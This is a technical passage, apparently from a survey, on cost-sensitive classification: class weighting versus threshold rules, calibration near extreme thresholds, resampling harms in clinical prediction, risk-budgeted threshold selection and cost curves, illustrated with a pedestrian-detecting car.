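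Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, make the comparison more precise by measuring the model's error against the noise in the data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. If the model's error is much smaller than the noise, estimate-then-optimise does best. If it is much larger, sample average approximation does best, followed by integrated training and then estimate-then-optimise. When the error and the noise are about equal, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest variance but the highest bias, and no method is always best. Some errors in the model also have almost no effect on decisions.

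This helps explain why cost-sensitive training gained more on the larger datasets that Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra used. More data reduce the noise but can't correct a linear model's shape. For the car, the noise depends more on the number of children in the training data than on the number of images, so it may stay large even in a huge collection. The proofs also assume decisions that vary smoothly, such as stock levels and investments, so they apply only by analogy to the choice between braking and driving on.

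In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe another risk of training for decisions with limited data. In a shortest-path test, three methods that train this way predicted travel costs whose distribution differed greatly from the true one. Yang and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a correction that can change each prediction by at most a fixed percentage. With a limit of 10 percent, a forecast of 20 minutes must stay between 18 and 22. In their tests, which included network flows, investment portfolios and ride-hailing subsidies, the corrected predictions led to better decisions than the original ones.

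### Why weights can fade in large networks

Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so developers have less reason to use weights to compensate for misspecification. These networks can also fit their training data perfectly, and the weights may then stop having any effect.

Suppose a network has reduced each image to a number x. The highest harmless training shape is at 0 and the lowest child is at 1. The network outputs log-odds of R(x − b), so it answers "child" when x is above b. Any b between 0 and 1 classifies every training image correctly, and the network can keep reducing its loss by increasing R, which makes its outputs more extreme. As R grows, the two images nearest the gap account for almost all of the loss. With weights of 99 to 1, the loss is lowest at about

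b = 1/2 − ln 99 / (2R).

Without weights, the boundary would be at 0.5 for every R. With a weight of 99, it is at 0.27 when R = 10, which gives children a wide safety margin, but at 0.48 when R = 100 and 0.498 when R = 1,000. The weight has less effect as R increases because it adds a fixed amount while the other terms keep growing.

Mathematicians had proved results of this kind for linear networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same happens in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256 and nine random starting points for each. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear relationship to the share of test images classified as dogs.

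Differently weighted networks also agreed about individual images. When each weighting's label was decided by a majority vote over the nine starting points, an average of 82 percent of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78 percent of the time. Flipping 5 percent of the training labels, which makes a perfect classifier impossible, hardly changed the results, because the network could still memorise the wrong labels.

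This is dangerous for a team that relies on the weights alone and still acts only when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. The team may believe that a missed child counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, while the finished network gives the two errors almost equal weight.

But most developers don't train for so long. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four. Stopping early therefore preserves some of the effect, but how much depends on when the developer stops.

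L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserves some of the weighting's effect. If the penalty holds R at 10 in the example, the boundary stays at 0.27. A stronger penalty that holds R at 8 moves it to about 0.21, although the costs haven't changed. Byrd and Lipton object that developers then have no principled way to choose the penalty that gives the right weighting. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of the effect, for reasons they couldn't establish. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

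Discarding examples from one class changed the networks' predictions, even where weighting had not. Elkan's theorem implies that reweighting and resampling have the same ideal solution, but a large network can reach different solutions depending on which method is used.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical explanation of the fading, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach. Weights can still be useful in practice. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their effect in a finite training run depends on how they change the margin (the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples) and on how well they match the training data to the conditions of use.

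Another remedy is to give the costly class a wider margin in the loss. In the example, the developers could multiply a child's log-odds by 1/3 inside the loss, so that a child needs to be three times as far from the boundary as a harmless shape to get the same loss. As R grows, the boundary now settles at 0.25, where (1 − b)/3 = b, so the effect no longer fades. But the factor of 1/3 doesn't follow from the cost ratio of 99, so developers have to find a suitable factor by testing.

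Many developers now keep a pre-trained network and retrain only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows mathematically that weighting the loss in a particular way during this retraining lowers the error on whichever class the model does worse on, as long as the classes are not too far apart. How far apart they can be depends partly on how rare the smaller class is. However, the comparison leaves the unweighted model's decision threshold unchanged, so the result doesn't show that weighting works better than moving the threshold.

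### Choosing and learning

Weights can lose their effect through fading, and Autor and colleagues argue that weights can also make a network learn less. They dispute the "aligned learning premise", their name for the belief that training on someone's real objective gives the best results on that objective.

In this theory, a classifier has to learn how likely each class is for a given image, and then choose an output based on those likelihoods. Class weights give the right incentive for the choice, since they raise the output for a dangerous class by the right amount. But they also push most outputs for that class towards 1, whatever the image shows, which reduces the reward for learning more from the image.

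The effect is easy to calculate. Take weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 and an average of 1. Suppose the network can't yet tell apart some images with an average probability of 0.30, and then learns to divide them into equal groups at 0.10 and 0.50. The table shows how much this reduces the expected loss per image, and does the same for a group at 0.01:

| What the network learns | Fall in log loss | Fall in weighted log loss |
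|---|---|---|
| To divide 0.30 into 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| To divide 0.01 into 0.002 and 0.018 | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

Weighting cuts the reward for distinguishing a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.50 by a factor of 13, but slightly increases the reward for distinguishing 0.002 from 0.018. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. They add that larger weights wouldn't restore the incentive lost at less extreme ones, because developers would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

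For the chip that can check only one feature, supporters of weighting could fairly reply that this is what they want, since the car brakes at both 0.10 and 0.50. A deep network, however, uses the same internal features for easy and hard images. Learning to recognise a leg may first help it separate 0.10 from 0.50, and later help it with a faint shape at 0.01. If so, a loss that removes the reward for separating 0.10 from 0.50 could slow down the learning needed for the faint shape. The calculation can't show whether this happens.

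Autor and colleagues tested it on 91,324 chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They used a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet for the X-rays and a vision transformer for the photographs. In most settings they gave one class 99 times the weight of each other class, and in one they weighted each X-ray class by its rarity. They ran each setting five times with weighted training and five times with ordinary training. After ordinary training, they applied the weights to the model's output probabilities, which they call ex post weighting.

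They compared the results on the weighted loss itself, where lower is better, and on classification utility, which credits each correct label with the weight of its class. These are the averages over five runs:

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: ex post | Utility: weighted training | Utility: ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
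| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Rare X-ray classes | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every setting, the networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than those trained without weights and weighted ex post. In six of the seven settings, even the worst ex post run beat the best weighted run. Ex post weighting improved utility by less, and two of the chest conditions showed no gain. This is expected, since a better probability changes the decision only if it crosses a boundary. For pneumonia, utility ranged from 0.284 to 0.296 with weighted training and from 0.296 to 0.318 with ex post weighting.

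Weighted training still beat ordinary training when the ordinary model's outputs were left unadjusted. A developer who removes the weights therefore has to account for the consequences of errors in the decision rule, or the system will get worse. This advantage also makes fading an unlikely explanation, because weights whose effect had faded could not have produced it. For pneumonia, the lowest losses came within the first ten passes through the data.

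The experiments don't prove that the networks learned less from weighted training. Autor and colleagues didn't recalibrate the weighted networks' outputs on held-out images, so part of the 7 percent gap in pneumonia loss could come from poor calibration, which is easy to correct, rather than from poorer discrimination. Comparing the two methods by AUROC, or after recalibrating both, would separate these causes.

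Tuning could also matter. Autor and colleagues changed the loss but mostly kept the standard training settings, which other researchers had developed for ordinary training. They scaled the weights to keep the starting loss the same, but did not search for the best settings for each method. A weight of, say, 10 followed by an adjusted threshold might have done better than a weight of 99. They also picked the best point in each run by its performance on the test images, which makes the figures for both methods somewhat optimistic.

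The size of the effect may depend on the task. Pneumonia made up only 0.3 percent of the training images, so a few cases could change the utility noticeably. In an earlier study with two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, three of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. Although their theory allows a separate penalty for every pair of label and true class, the experiments used only one weight per class.

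### Other comparisons

Research on boosting methods such as AdaBoost had already raised doubts about putting costs into training. *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms* (Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues, 2016) tests 15 cost-sensitive versions of AdaBoost, published over two decades, against four theoretical frameworks, including decision theory and the theory of margins. Only three passed every test.

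Nikolaou and colleagues then compared the algorithms on 18 datasets with 21 degrees of imbalance. Once calibrated, the three that had passed performed equally well and beat all the others. They recommended the original AdaBoost with calibrated probabilities and a shifted threshold, since it was the simplest and most flexible.

A year earlier, Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro (2015), in *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part II*, preferred to put the costs into the examples' initial training weights. The two studies differ on where the costs belong, but both favour a simple method over the elaborate versions that change the algorithm.

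Image classifiers with many classes allow a different test, because some confusions are worse than others. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) measures how bad a mistake is by the distance between the two confused classes in a tree of categories, so confusing two breeds of dog is milder than confusing a dog with a lorry. Two simple changes to the training loss did better than the few modern methods available, but there was a trade-off between making fewer mistakes and making milder ones.

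Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found a flaw in how researchers had judged such methods by the average severity of mistakes. Networks trained to take account of the family tree had a lower average partly because they made a larger number of mild mistakes. Suppose a network makes five mistakes of severity 10 and five of severity 1, for an average of 5.5. Ten more mistakes of severity 1 would lower the average to 3.25 but raise the total harm from 55 to 65.

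Karthik and colleagues instead train the network with ordinary log loss and apply the cost matrix to its probabilities at test time. The method takes a few lines of code and has no extra settings to tune, but it works only if the network's probabilities are reliable.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, compared both approaches on nine real datasets from several fields. The way the system made decisions generally affected the cost more than the training loss did. This agrees with the X-ray results, where ignoring costs did worse than either way of including them.

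Weighting may help more when costs vary from one example to another. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tests several cost-sensitive methods on fixed features from pre-trained networks. The differences between methods were small and went in both directions. One form of reweighting improved results on several datasets, by at most 0.6 percentage points. The examples that focal loss gives less weight to were often the costly ones in these datasets, because human labellers agreed about them most strongly.

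Fine-tuning the whole network reduced costs by much more than any of these methods, and weighting may have helped somewhat there. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* suggests that fine-tuning can create features that, unlike the fixed ones, predict how costly an example is. Autor and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained networks, but found that class weights made the results worse. The two findings are compatible because example weights can teach the network which images are costly, while class weights add no information about individual images. The stakes also varied from person to person with the loans and Scott's charity letters.

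Most of these comparisons support using calibrated probabilities and putting the costs in the decision rule, and they indicate that a system has to include the costs somewhere. The evidence for weighting is strongest for simple models with plenty of data, and weighting may also help when costs vary between examples. None of the studies covers a detector that has to find objects as well as label them, a controller whose response determines the harm, or tailored proper losses in deep networks. To fill these gaps, researchers could train the same pedestrian detector with weights of 1, 10 and 99 and with a tailored loss, tune and recalibrate each version separately, and count the collisions and needless stops at each version's best threshold.

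## Are the probabilities accurate where the costly decisions fall?

A separate decision rule relies on the model's probabilities near its threshold, and for grave errors that threshold is close to zero. The car brakes at 0.01, so if the model gives 0.008 when the probability should be 0.015, the car fails to brake when it should. Flores and colleagues note that a team with one fixed cost ratio needs calibration only at the threshold. Scores elsewhere can be badly wrong as long as they fall on the correct side of it. Calibration at the threshold is hard to check when the dangerous event is rare.

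### Counting rare events

Suppose engineers want to confirm, with 95 percent confidence, that shapes scored near 0.01 are children 1 percent of the time, to within 0.002. The margin of error for a frequency p measured on n cases is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting it to 0.002 gives

n = 0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96 / 0.002)² ≈ 9,500.

People therefore have to label 9,500 shapes with scores near 0.01, of which about 95 will be children. If one shape in fifty scores in that range, the cameras must record 475,000 shapes. For the same relative accuracy, checking a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1 takes only 96 cases, and checking 0.001 to within 0.0002 takes about 96,000. Checking any small probability this accurately takes roughly 95 positive cases, so adding pictures of bags helps only if pictures of children are added too.

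### Good averages, bad thresholds

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all scores, most of which are far from the threshold. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 98 percent of shapes, while the other 2 percent score 0.005 but 3 percent of them are children. Its ECE is 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, close to the perfect value of 0, but among 100,000 shapes the car would drive past 2,000 of this kind, including 60 children.

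Binning can hide even more of the error. The usual calculation sorts scores into ten bins of equal width, and the lowest one, from 0 to 0.1, covers everything near the car's threshold. Half the shapes in that bin might score 0.005, with 2 percent of them being children, while the other half score 0.05, with 3.5 percent being children. The average score and the fraction that are children would then both be 0.0275, so the bin would show no error.

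It is better to check all the cases below the threshold together. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the most any user could gain from recalibration is closely tied to the gap between scores and outcomes above or below a cut-off, provided the correction never decreases as the score rises. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) show in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* that the share of dangerous cases among those a system clears equals their average score plus the average amount by which their true risk exceeds their score. If a system clears 5 percent of its inputs, an ECE of 0.01 could in the worst case come entirely from those inputs, and their true risk would then be 20 percentage points above their average score.

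Messoudi and Mansar tested models that return decision scores instead of text. One was Jev, whose developer, TypeSafe AI, advertises calibrated probabilities. On a collection of AI agents' recorded actions, labelled safe or unsafe, Jev had a modest expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076. If Jev were perfectly calibrated, at most 15 percent of the records cleared for scoring below 0.15 would be unsafe. In fact 33 percent were, though that is only two of six records. Another model, Span-01, had an ECE of 0.101, and 27 percent of the 22 records it cleared were unsafe.

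Errors near an extreme threshold can also make the worse model look better. *A Free Knob* (2026) compares two versions of a storm-prediction model on how well they place the most intense weather. One version scored 29.5 percent lower than the other at a fixed extreme threshold, but 5.3 percent higher after each version was given its own correction, fitted on held-out data. A team that compares two pedestrian detectors at an untuned low threshold could likewise discard the better one.

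### One score, different risks

A calibrated model can still give the same score to shapes with very different risks. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the extra loss from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones into two parts.

Miscalibration causes the first part. Let c be the actual frequency of children among shapes with a given score, and t the threshold. If the score and c are on the same side of t, miscalibration costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it adds a cost per shape of

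(FP + FN) × |c − t|.

For shapes that score 0.003 but are children 3 percent of the time, this is 100 × 0.02 = 2. Recalibration removes this part if there is enough data to estimate c. Moving the threshold also removes it if c never falls as the score rises. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule based on the score alone can do better.

The second part comes from grouping loss, the spread of true risks among cases with the same score. Suppose 0.8 percent of the shapes that score 0.008 are children. Nine-tenths of these shapes appear in daylight, when the risk is 0.2 percent, and the rest at dusk, when it is 6.2 percent. The car drives past them all. Braking at dusk would save 100 × (0.062 − 0.01) = 5.2 per dusk shape, or 0.52 averaged over the group. Recalibration can't recover any of this, because it gives every shape with the same score the same new score. Recovering it requires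 further training or a correction that also uses the light level.

Engineers rarely know the true risks, but they can estimate their variance V by dividing the cases with similar scores into regions and comparing outcomes between regions. When c is below t, the extra cost per case lies between

(FP + FN) × [V − c(t − c)], or zero if that is negative,

and

½ (FP + FN) × [√(V + (t − c)²) − (t − c)].

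In the dusk example, V is 0.000324, so the limits are 0.03 and 0.81, a wide range for decisions about children. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the upper limit is the best possible only for a threshold of 0.5, which is far from the car's threshold.

They tested these estimates on hate-speech detection, using six pre-trained models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The estimated cost of miscalibration explained 88 percent of the variation in how much isotonic regression helped, while ECE explained very little. The grouping estimate explained about half of the variation in what further training added, while standard measures such as ECE and AUROC explained at most a tenth.

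More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining the model's last layer, or training a second model on its outputs and the original inputs, improved decisions further, but took up to about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately within regions took less computing time than these methods but improved decisions less. The study did not test a tailored loss, which should reward a model for separating dusk from daylight when the average risk is near the threshold.

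### When class frequencies change

Calibration also depends on how common each class is. Suppose a specialist clinic, where 20 percent of tumours are malignant, trains a model that a screening programme then uses on tumours of which only 2 percent are malignant. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard correction for a probability p:

p′ = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·s].

Here r is the new frequency of positive cases divided by the old one, and s is the same ratio for negative cases. In this example r = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 and s = 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. A stated risk of 30 percent becomes

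0.03 / (0.03 + 0.8575) = 0.034.

If doctors treat patients at a risk of 10 percent or more, this patient should go untreated. The programme could instead keep the scores unchanged and raise the threshold to 58 percent, which leads to the same decisions.

The formula assumes that malignant tumours look the same in both places, and that benign ones do too. Screening probably finds smaller tumours than specialists see, in which case correcting for frequency alone is not enough. The correction also requires the new frequency, which can be difficult to know when a car moves between motorways and school streets.

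*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in using Jev to detect misbehaviour by language models. Jev ranked cases well on most of the benchmarks, with a median AUROC of 0.886. But its average probability often differed from the actual frequency of misbehaviour, and its median ECE was 0.168. The paper recommends using ten labelled examples per task to choose a threshold. That helped where Jev had raised too few alarms, but slightly worsened results on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels. Ten examples would also provide almost no information about how well a threshold of 0.01 works.

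### Unfamiliar inputs

A model may also be confidently wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a simple model computes the log-odds that a picture shows a child as −4.6 times the amount of shiny, crumpled surface in it. At an amount of 1, which is typical of a bag, the probability is 0.01. A child wrapped in a foil blanket might have an amount of 3. The log-odds are then −13.8, and the model gives a probability of one in a million, even though its training data contained no such picture.

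Recalibration on ordinary images doesn't solve this. A temperature of 2 would raise the probability to 0.001, still too low for the car to brake. Any strictly increasing correction would still give the child a lower probability than every ordinary bag. The car would need a separate test for unfamiliar shapes, and would slow down when it detected one.

Results from Messoudi and Mansar give some evidence that calibration doesn't carry over between tasks. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 for detecting harmful prompts and 0.290 for finding relevant scientific papers. Positive cases made up 44 percent of the first test set and 51 percent of the second, so class frequencies explain little of the difference. But the two tasks define a positive case differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

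### Does weighting cope better with change?

Putting the costs in the training loss doesn't avoid these problems. Suppose the specialist clinic had weighted malignant tumours by 9 and told doctors to treat patients who scored above 0.5. The patient with a stated risk of 30 percent would ideally get a weighted score of 0.79. In the screening programme, that score would still lead to treatment, although the risk there is 3.4 percent. The same frequency correction would lower the score to 0.24, and the patient would correctly go untreated.

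The problem is harder to notice in the weighted model, because an auditor has to undo the weights before comparing the model's scores with outcomes. If the model gives only a label, the auditor can still count false alarms, but can't see which scores to correct.

Weights of 99 to 1 add 4.6 to the log-odds for the child in the foil blanket, raising them from −13.8 to −9.2. The weighted score is 0.0001, far below its threshold of 0.5, so the car drives on. Weighting might still help if it led the model to learn features that work better in new conditions, but Autor and colleagues did not test this in their X-ray and photograph experiments.

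Developers can prepare for change more directly by training one model for the worst of several sets of conditions. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) prove in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that this generally makes calibration uneven across those conditions, even with an ideal learner. Suppose that a certain shape looks the same in pictures from both places, but has a 4 percent chance of being a child near schools and only a 0.1 percent chance on motorways. The model that minimises the worst-case log loss gives a probability of 0.04 in both places, which is accurate near schools but 40 times too high on motorways. The training protects against the worse case, but it makes the car brake needlessly on motorways, which a model with information about its location could avoid.

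### Damage from resampling in clinical models

Besides their study of ovarian tumours, van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran simulations to test how training on rebalanced data affects calibration, using 24 combinations of sample size, event frequency and number of predictors. When 1 percent of patients had the event, rebalanced models typically overstated its odds at least 90-fold. That is close to the factor of 99 expected from raising the event's share of the training data from 1 percent to 50 percent. Rebalancing did not systematically improve the AUROC.

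Correcting the average log-odds removed the overestimate in almost every simulation. The exception was a model with 24 predictors trained on about 25 patients with the event and 25 without. SMOTE, which creates synthetic positive records, also tended to make the probabilities too extreme, and correcting the average can't fix that.

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to six learning algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines. Models trained on rebalanced data again overestimated risks, except for some random forests trained on duplicated positive cases. Rebalancing improved discrimination for support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests, but often worsened it for other methods. After recalibration, models trained on rebalanced data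 were rarely better calibrated than those trained on the original data. This recalibration corrected only the average predicted risk, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have corrected more of the miscalibration.

The pattern also holds in real patient data. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and clearly increased the squared error of the probabilities. In one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, discarding negative cases (undersampling) raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. The original model's probabilities were already far too extreme, so undersampling followed by recalibration might have been worthwhile there, but Andersen and colleagues didn't test recalibration.

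Liu did, on five small datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. The average ECE was:

| Training method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 |

After recalibration, models trained with SMOTE had a lower ECE than models trained on the original data without recalibration. But Liu didn't report the ECE of recalibrated models trained on the original data, which is needed to justify using SMOTE. The AUROC was 0.848 after SMOTE and Platt scaling, against 0.850 for the original data without recalibration.

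Class weights did surprisingly little harm, given that an ideal learner would multiply the odds by the ratio of the weights. This doesn't show that a weight of 99 is harmless, because four of the five datasets were only mildly imbalanced. The random forests also grew their trees without a depth limit, so many final branches probably held a single class, and weights can't change the proportions there.

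The frequency correction works after random undersampling or duplication, because these change only how common the classes are. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* found that such a correction generally improved on the uncorrected models, in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. The correction failed after SMOTE in Liu's tests, where it raised the ECE for one type of model from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.026. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE also changes what positive cases look like.

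Recalibrating a model for another hospital requires data from that hospital. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a stroke model trained with SMOTE had a squared error of 0.180 at a second hospital. Recalibration on that hospital's outcomes reduced the error to 0.123, about the same as the 0.122 for the model without SMOTE or recalibration.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and found that none reported a measure of calibration, so many researchers wouldn't have noticed the damage to their models' probabilities.

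### Limiting missed cases directly

A team that doesn't trust the probabilities can set a limit on missed cases and test whether a threshold meets it. Messoudi and Mansar do this with a method called Learn Then Test. Their limit, or risk budget, applies to the share of dangerous cases among those that the system clears. The procedure is:

1. Fix the model and an ordered list of thresholds before looking at the test cases.
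2. For each threshold, count the cases it clears, n, and the dangerous ones among them, k.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer dangerous cases if the true share were equal to the budget.
4. Approve the threshold if this probability is at most 10 percent, and stop at the first failure.
5. Use the approved threshold that clears the most cases, or clear nothing if none passes.

The chance of approving any threshold that breaks the budget is then at most 10 percent, however badly calibrated the scores are. This requires the test cases to be independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate. With no dangerous cases among those cleared, the smallest n for a budget of α is

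ln 0.10 / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

A budget of 5 percent needs 45 cleared cases, a budget of 1 percent needs 230, and a budget of 0.1 percent needs 2,302. A single dangerous case among those cleared raises the number needed for the 1 percent budget from 230 to 388.

Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn Then Test with two simpler rules on six datasets, at budgets from 5 to 50 percent. One rule treated the scores as accurate and set the threshold equal to the budget. The other chose the threshold that cleared the largest number of harmless cases while staying within the budget on the labelled sample. On new test data, the first rule exceeded the budget in 42 percent of settings and the second in 52 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for Learn Then Test. Each percentage leaves out the settings where that rule cleared nothing, so the three cover different sets of settings.

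At strict budgets, the method often approved no threshold. With a budget of 5 percent, it approved one for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. For the rest, the system has to treat every case as dangerous, which might be acceptable for a filter that blocks messages, but not for a car, which would brake at every shape. Between 44 and 67 percent of the test cases were positive, so the study also provides little evidence about rare dangers.

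When a danger is rare, the error budget must be chosen carefully. If 1 percent of shapes are children, a car that never brakes meets a budget of 1 percent. Suppose instead that a car drives past 9,000 of 10,000 shapes, including 9 of the 100 children. Only 0.1 percent of the shapes it passes are children, but it misses 9 percent of the children. If children become four times as common but look the same as before, the share of children among the shapes it passes rises to about 0.4 percent, while the share of children it misses stays at 9 percent.

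Neyman–Pearson classification limits the second kind of figure, the error rate within a class, and then minimises the other error. Its guarantee therefore still holds if the class frequencies change, but it needs more data on the dangerous class. Showing with the same 90 percent confidence that the car misses fewer than 1 percent of children would take at least 230 pictures of children with no misses.

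*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both kinds of error by leaving some cases undecided. A car could slow down when a case is undecided. Stricter limits or less data leave more cases undecided. The paper bounds this increase under extra assumptions about how the error rates change near the thresholds, but the error guarantee doesn't need them. Neither kind of limit would cover the child in the foil blanket if the test pictures contained no one like that.

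## Are the costs known when the model is trained?

A car that brakes at a probability of 0.01 relies on the cost of 99 for a missed child as much as on the model's probabilities. Developers often have to train the model before anyone has settled such costs, and often nobody has written them down. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) points out that costs change with time and place. Provost and Fawcett say that in fraud detection they change with staffing and reimbursement. Costs can also differ between two patients in one clinic. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a man with school-age children who would rather have a needless prostate biopsy than risk a late diagnosis, and an older man whose doctor doubts the value of early detection.

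Weighting the training loss requires a cost ratio before deployment, while a decision rule doesn't need one until someone uses the model. How much this difference matters depends on how hard it is to correct a wrong ratio.

### Correcting a ratio of 20 to 99

Suppose the developers thought that missing a child was 20 times as bad as a needless stop, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.048. They later conclude that the ratio should have been 99. The model is calibrated, and the last 10,000 shapes fell into four groups:

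| Score | Shapes | Children | Best action at 20 to 1 | Best action at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8,000 | 16 | Drive on | Drive on |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | Drive on | Brake |
| 0.04 | 500 | 20 | Drive on | Brake |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | Brake | Brake |

The wrong ratio affects only the two middle groups, which contain 1,500 shapes, 40 of them children. Driving past all 1,500 costs 40 × 99 = 3,960, and braking for them would have cost 1,500 − 40 = 1,460. The old threshold therefore added 2,500, raising the total from 3,444 to 5,944.

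If the costs are in a decision rule, the team only has to lower the threshold from 0.048 to 0.01 and check the model's calibration near the new value.

If the developers instead trained with a weight of 20 on children and a cut at 0.5, the four groups would ideally score 0.04, 0.29, 0.45 and 0.83. The team can divide the odds by 20 to recover the probabilities, or keep the weighted scores and lower the cut to 20 / (20 + 99), about 0.17. Either is easy if the camera outputs scores and somebody recorded the weight. If a customer mistook the weighted scores for probabilities and cut them at 0.01, the car would brake for all 10,000 shapes, at a cost of 9,844. Both corrections are only approximate for a real network, because the effect of the weights may have faded, so the team might need to recalibrate on labelled images.

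If the camera outputs only labels, there is no score to invert. All 9,500 shapes in the first three groups are labelled "no child", so the car has to treat them alike. Braking for them all would cost more than driving past them, so the extra 2,500 remains until the developers retrain with a weight of 99.

A perception model trained against a controller usually needs retraining as well when the costs change. The risk term Corso and colleagues used raises each score by an amount that depends on the danger in that image, so no single formula can convert the scores to a new cost ratio.

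### When the best model depends on the costs

Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough, even with calibrated scores. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (Shifman Abukasis, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital where 1,000 people are waiting for a COVID-19 test and 100 of them are infected. Missing an infected person costs 19 times as much as a false positive. A simple model flags the 200 people with a high fever, 80 of whom are infected. If a false positive costs 1, the model's 120 false positives and 20 missed infections cost 120 + 20 × 19 = 500.

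Then the hospital finds that it has only 100 test kits. All 200 people have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Picking 100 at random finds 40 infected people and raises the cost to 60 + 60 × 19 = 1,200. Another model flags 80 people, 60 of whom are infected, at a cost of 780. It is the better model only when kits are scarce. Shifman Abukasis and colleagues therefore adjust the costs and retrain until the number of people flagged fits the supply.

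A more detailed model might have ranked the 200 people with fever and avoided the problem. A separate decision rule is therefore the better choice when the costs are uncertain and the model gives detailed scores. Developers with a very small model may have to retrain it whichever approach they choose, or train it from the start for a range of ratios, as with the envelope loss.

### Cost curves

A team that knows only a range for the ratio can still compare models. Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, combine the frequency of positive cases, p, and the two costs into one number:

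x = p·FN / (p·FN + (1 − p)·FP).

A cost curve plots the classifier's cost against x:

y = (share of positives missed) × x + (share of negatives flagged) × (1 − x).

Here y is the cost as a fraction of what it would be if every answer were wrong. For a classifier with a fixed threshold, the curve is a straight line from its false-positive rate at x = 0 to its false-negative rate at x = 1.

Holte and Drummond plot the costs of two classifiers for Japanese credit applications, a C4.5 decision tree and a rule based on a single question. The lines cross at x = 0.445. The tree costs less to the left, and the single-question rule costs less to the right. In this dataset, 44.5 percent of the applications are positive, meaning approved, so x is 0.445 when both errors cost the same, and the two classifiers are equally accurate. At that frequency, the single-question rule costs less whenever wrongly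 rejecting an application costs more than wrongly approving one.

The plot also shows when a classifier is worse than giving every case the same answer. Drummond and Holte roughly repeated some of Domingos's experiments comparing MetaCost with resampling. On one dataset, at cost ratios of 5 and 10, neither oversampling nor undersampling did better than giving every case the same answer.

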